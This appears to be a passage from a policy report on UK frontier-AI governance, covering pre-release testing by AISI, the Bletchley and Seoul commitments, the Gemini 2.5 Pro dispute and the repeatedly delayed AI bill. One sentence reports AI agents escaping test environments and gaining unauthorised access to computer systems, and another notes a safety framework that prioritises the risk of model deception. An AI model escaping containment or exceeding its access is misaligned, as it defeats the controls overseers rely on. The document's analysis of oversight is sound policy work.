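The arrangement began in May 2023, before the summit. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and got each to agree to let British officials test models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The following month he announced that they would give "early or priority access". The government had negotiated that wording with the companies but not the technical details, and a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what it meant.

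Officials then asked for the models' weights. The companies refused outright, and the government dropped the request once it was clear that a chat interface was enough to run its tests. The two sides eventually compromised by agreeing that the companies would not log the tests and the testers would not enter classified information. Clifford did not mention the earlier request for weights when he told MPs in November 2023 that Britain was "not asking at this stage" for full weights, because it did not need them.

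In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, delivered at Bletchley, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would test the safety of new models together before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" Britain had to their models. The UK government called the result a "ground-breaking plan" in *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*.

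In late April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind had given AISI access to its models before release, but three other major developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had not. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models that March without AISI testing them. Its co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg of Meta said that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

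The companies may not have broken a promise, because no published text shows that they made one. The only document to come out of the session is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair. In it, the companies and governments "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. It does not commit any company to giving AISI a model. It also asks governments to see that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", which for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta meant the United States. Clegg's answer, though awkward for the British government, was consistent with the text.

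There is decent evidence on the other side. Clifford, who had helped arrange the summit, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee six days after it that the companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next generation of models before deployment. He said they had made the agreement in good faith, though it was not binding: "In theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow." He also told MPs that the statement from the second day included a promise of access, but it did not. Detailed access agreements with the three leading developers were still being negotiated.

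Clark and Clegg are not known to have denied that there was an agreement. The most likely explanation is that the companies gave some kind of spoken assurance, nobody settled the terms, and Sunak made it sound firmer than it was when he announced it.

AISI had begun testing some models before release, according to techUK's account of the institute's third progress report. But the headline results in the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report*, published just before the Seoul summit, came from models that were already public. By January 2025, TIME reported that the institute had tested sixteen models, at least three of them before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of those three, only Gemini Ultra came out before the Seoul summit. AISI keeps many of its findings private, so Politico may have missed some tests. Based on what is publicly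 known, though, the testing agreement was working with one major developer when Donelan vouched for the Bletchley agreements.

Testing worked better afterwards. Narayan (2025) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer to a parliamentary question, that more than 30 models had been tested, some before release and all with the developers' voluntary cooperation.

### Was it too early to legislate?

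Donelan's claim also mattered because she used the Bletchley agreement to argue against a law. After the King's Speech of November 2023, a Commons committee asked her whether to expect an AI bill in that session of Parliament. She said no, according to the UK Parliament transcript, and cited the "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing" as one of the things the government was doing instead. By the Seoul summit, her main argument was that any law would be out of date before it took effect.

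This argument had some merit. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that the science of evaluations was not strong enough to "confidently rule out all risks", and a law that fixed particular tests or thresholds in 2024 might have become outdated. But a law could have required companies to give AISI access, or to tell it when a model reached a threshold, and neither duty depends much on the state of the science. Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official, had told the committee in November 2023 that the government had seen no evidence that existing regulators lacked the powers they needed, but he was talking about AI's use in particular sectors. No regulator was responsible for frontier models, and Mian said that safety was where "the gap" had been.

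In February 2024 the government said it would consider binding requirements for the companies building the most powerful AI systems, because voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk", according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. Ministers and their critics therefore disagreed mostly about when to introduce binding requirements, and the government had not said what would persuade it to introduce them.

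On the day of the Seoul announcement, Computer Weekly asked DSIT whether voluntary commitments were enough, given the problems with access. The department said the agreements "speak for themselves" and pointed to the companies' geographic spread and a new network of safety institutes, but did not address access.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up the same question in a report later that month, saying that the reports about access, if true, would undermine AISI's mission. The committee asked the government to list the models AISI had tested before release and those it had been unable to get, to say whether developers had refused any changes AISI requested, and to name any company that had denied AISI access. It also asked what criteria would trigger a decision to legislate. Computer Weekly asked DSIT whether it had tested all the models the companies had agreed to provide,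 and received no response.

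## What did British governments do to hold companies to the pledges?

British ministers relied mainly on telling companies that the government expected them to keep their pledges. Labour promised to legislate but had not introduced a bill by early December 2026. When a signatory was accused in 2025 of breaking the pledges, ministers did not say whether it had.

Sunak's government had almost no time to follow up. He called a general election on 22 May 2024, the second day of the summit, and lost office in July, seven months before the companies' safety frameworks were due. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had addressed its final report to whoever won the election, according to Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. Labour therefore inherited the committee's request for a list of the models AISI had been unable to test.

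### Labour's promised bill

During the campaign Peter Kyle, who became secretary of state at DSIT, said he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests, TIME reported. In its manifesto, Labour promised binding requirements for the few companies developing the most powerful models. DSIT repeated the promise in a written answer in January 2025, saying its proposals would "build on the voluntary commitments secured at the Seoul and Bletchley AI Summits" and put AISI on a permanent footing. DSIT gave no date and did not say which pledges would become legal duties. A law giving AISI access to models would have been very different from one letting the government set thresholds.

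By February, the government had reportedly delayed its AI safety bill to bring it closer to the Trump administration's hands-off approach. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, gave a similar warning in March. This was her reading of the government's motives, and ministers had not given it as a reason. Her reading is plausible because eleven of the twenty signatories are American and a British law would have applied mostly to them.

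DSIT did not commit to a date for a consultation either. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*, written by a parliamentarian who had asked for one, quotes the reply that departments were "working proactively with regulators".

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, six weeks after the Paris summit, and published nothing that day about its safety tests. The best timeline of what followed is PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. PauseAI is a campaign group and was preparing a protest against Google, but press reports support most of the timeline's dates.

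On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a safety report because the release was "experimental", but that it had already run safety tests. By then Google had offered the model to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. It published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The card was six pages long according to Fortune and eight according to TIME, and it did not mention outside testers. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations, which found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The document mentioned external testers but didn't name them. A longer report appeared in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025).

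PauseAI accused Google of breaking two of the Seoul commitments. It said Google had violated the spirit of paragraph I, on assessing risks before deployment, by publishing its report late and without mentioning outside testing. It also said Google had explicitly violated paragraph VIII, on explaining what part governments and other outsiders play, because the company would not tell reporters whether AISI had tested the model.

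An MP raised the dispute in Parliament in June, asking whether the secretary of state would talk to Google about compliance. He received two more questions on 2 July: what assessment he had made of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and what he was doing to make sure that all the signatories honoured their commitments.

Feryal Clark, a junior minister at DSIT, answered the first question on 2 July in a reply titled *Google*. Clark (2025) wrote that "we expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements". She added that AISI was talking to all major developers, including Google DeepMind, about putting their safety frameworks into practice. She also welcomed Google's latest framework, which gave priority to the risk of deception by AI models. Five days later she gave an identical answer to the question about Gemini, although that question asked for an assessment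 rather than a meeting. Her reply about the other signatories left out the references to Google but was otherwise the same.

On 29 August PauseAI's British branch released an open letter to Google from 60 parliamentarians of several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". (Both TIME and Fortune date the Seoul summit to February 2024 in their reports on the letter. It took place in May.) The letter made three demands of Google:

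- to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, whether or not the company calls the release experimental;
- to publish safety reports on a set timetable;
- to name the government bodies and other outsiders that test each model, and say when they did so.

A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that its models underwent safety checks "including by UK AISI". But Google also told the magazine that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing the model. It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other outside testers.

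### Did Google break the commitments?

Google has a decent defence of the report's timing. The companies promised to "publicly report" what their models could do, but the text sets no deadline. A strict release-day deadline might also encourage companies to rush their tests, and it would not address risks that arise while a company is still using the model internally.

The defence is still not very satisfying. People would take a promise to report on a model to mean a report at about the time they can use it, and a company that wanted an extra month could have had that written into the text. Calling the model "experimental" also does little to excuse the delay when the company has given it to hundreds of millions of people.

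Google said it had done its own tests, and the late report does not prove otherwise. The Seoul text did not oblige Google to give AISI the model first. The delay in giving AISI access is harder to reconcile with the Bletchley agreement on testing.

The accusation about paragraph VIII is the strongest. In April, Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about AISI, and the public had to wait until late August for an answer. That is hard to reconcile with a promise to explain the role of governments. Google could argue that the paragraph calls for a general account of how it works with outsiders, not a list of testers for every model.

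OpenAI also disappointed critics that spring by publishing no safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". That argument tested the weak point in the definition of frontier AI. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind was in London.

### What ministers' answers say about monitoring

Clark's answers show that AISI was talking to companies about their frameworks, but not that anyone in government was checking whether companies kept the commitments. A framework sets out what a company plans to do, whereas the question about Gemini concerned what Google had done with one model. DSIT may have made an assessment and kept it private, but Clark did not mention one in either answer.

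The reply about the other signatories is more telling, because part of that check was easy. The deadline for publishing a framework had passed five months earlier, and an official could have found out in an afternoon which of the twenty companies had missed it. Stelling and colleagues found six that had published nothing. Clark mentioned none of them, and her phrase "all major developers" may not cover all the signatories.

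There is a case for handling these matters privately. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI "has no legal power to compel companies to share models" and depends on their goodwill. A minister who publicly accused Google of breaking its word might have made it harder for AISI to get the next Gemini model. Nobody in government seems to have given this as the reason for the caution. If it was the reason, the government had little freedom to criticise the companies whose models it most wanted to test.

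In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI access to Gemini 3 before its release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on the models it could test, because of commercial and security sensitivities. Four months later he told the Commons that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, and specifically with Anthropic on its Mythos model, according to the transcript published by Westminster Brief.

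Some secrecy is reasonable, since the name of an unreleased model can be commercially valuable. But the question asked about models that were already public, and it is less clear why the government could not name those. If neither the company nor the government will say whether AISI had access, the public can't check compliance with paragraph VIII.

### Still no bill in 2026

In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, a speaker complained that the government had "stalled" on the promised law, which it was supposed to introduce in that session of Parliament (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Part of the speaker's argument was that companies had to prepare for potentially heavy-handed measures without knowing whether these would ever arrive.

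On 20 May MPs pressed Narayan on the same subject. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, said that AISI's testing had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan replied that some of the images were illegal and that there were "ongoing conversations on further policy". When the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked where the AI bill was, Narayan answered with figures on the government's plan for AI and economic growth.

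The government did pursue some legislation on AI. Narayan pointed to powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content, and a cybersecurity bill covered data centres. These measures deal with how people use AI or with the infrastructure behind it, but they don't require a developer to assess a frontier model, keep to a threshold or let AISI test it. In a June debate, also on Parallel Parliament, another speaker in the Lords contrasted the cybersecurity bill with the government's hesitation over AI safety, which the speaker attributed to a fear of impeding growth.

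DSIT, the department responsible for the pledges, ceased to exist the following month. On 22 July the UK government moved AI strategy and AISI from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. It also created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government, supported by a prime ministerial adviser. The government's explanation of the changes does not mention the Seoul commitments, but responsibility for them presumably moved to the Cabinet Office with the rest of AI strategy. The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister but gave it no new legal powers.

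### The committees press for an answer

That summer, AI agents escaped from test environments and gained unauthorised access to computer systems. On 4 September Onwurah asked Narayan, by then a minister attending Cabinet, whether companies' voluntary commitments "remain sufficient" or the government was considering additional legal requirements. In her letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she requested a reply by 18 September. She also raised what she called a clear conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, who had helped Sunak arrange the Bletchley testing agreement, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research.

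On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This left a law possible but was much vaguer than the January 2025 answer, which had promised one.

Soon afterwards, Narayan said at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit, which is not the same as a ban.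 The argument also has little to do with the Seoul commitments, because companies can train their models abroad and offer them to British users.

Byrne's committee held a hearing on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded. AISI and senior officials appeared last. Byrne said afterwards that the officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act", according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). This is Byrne's summary, not the officials' wording, but it is consistent with Narayan's letter.

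### "Guardrails for growth"

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's work but said that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and a public body disagree about whether a model is safe.

The last of these is clearest in the case of Alder, the invented company with the biological weapons test. Suppose AISI repeated that test on the model with its safeguards on, and its volunteers completed 43 per cent of the steps, which is above Alder's threshold of 40 per cent. Alder's own volunteers had completed only 12 per cent. Under the Seoul text, Alder could still rely on its own figure and release the model, and AISI could only try to persuade it otherwise.

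The report identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Eight closely match points that the Seoul text leaves to companies or does not cover.

| Gap identified by the committee | What the Seoul commitments offer |
| --- | --- |
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Each company sets its own thresholds |
| Legal powers of access to models | No right of access for any government |
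| Independent verification of safety claims | Companies explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved |
| Controls on training, containment and internal use | Risk assessment during training "as appropriate", and nothing specific on internal use |
| Safety evidence before release | Risk assessment before deployment, with no deadline for publishing it |
| Mandatory reporting of incidents | No duty to report |
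| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Companies promise to halt of their own accord |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | No separate rule for models with public weights |

The other two gaps are liability and protection for whistleblowers, which the commitments don't cover.

The committee's most basic disagreement with the Seoul approach is over who decides which risks society should accept. It said these decisions "must ultimately rest with Government", accountable to Parliament, whereas paragraph II of the commitments leaves them to each company. Among other measures, it recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

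A British law would also have limits. The committee acknowledged that most leading models are developed by companies based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could set conditions for offering a model in Britain, but it could not easily stop an American company from training one in America. Partly for this reason, the committee also wanted an international convention and began collecting evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure one. The government normally has two months to reply to a select committee, so its formal response was not due until January 2027.

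On 30 November, Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister that year, told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons committees, that humans had to remain in control of AI. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he set out four principles: control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good. He said developers should report incidents rapidly and independent experts should check how they manage risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories. Both ideas go beyond the Seoul text. Burnham said some people in the leading companies had told him that intervention was needed, and he presented the principles as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails".

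In a BBC interview six days later, his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law that would have put them into practice by requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Reynolds warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone. Donelan had raised a different objection in 2024.

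Reynolds's concern is serious because Britain imports most of its frontier AI, and a company might well delay a British release to avoid a separate round of tests. It is less persuasive against lighter duties. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so a similar British rule would add little to what most of the American signatories must already do.
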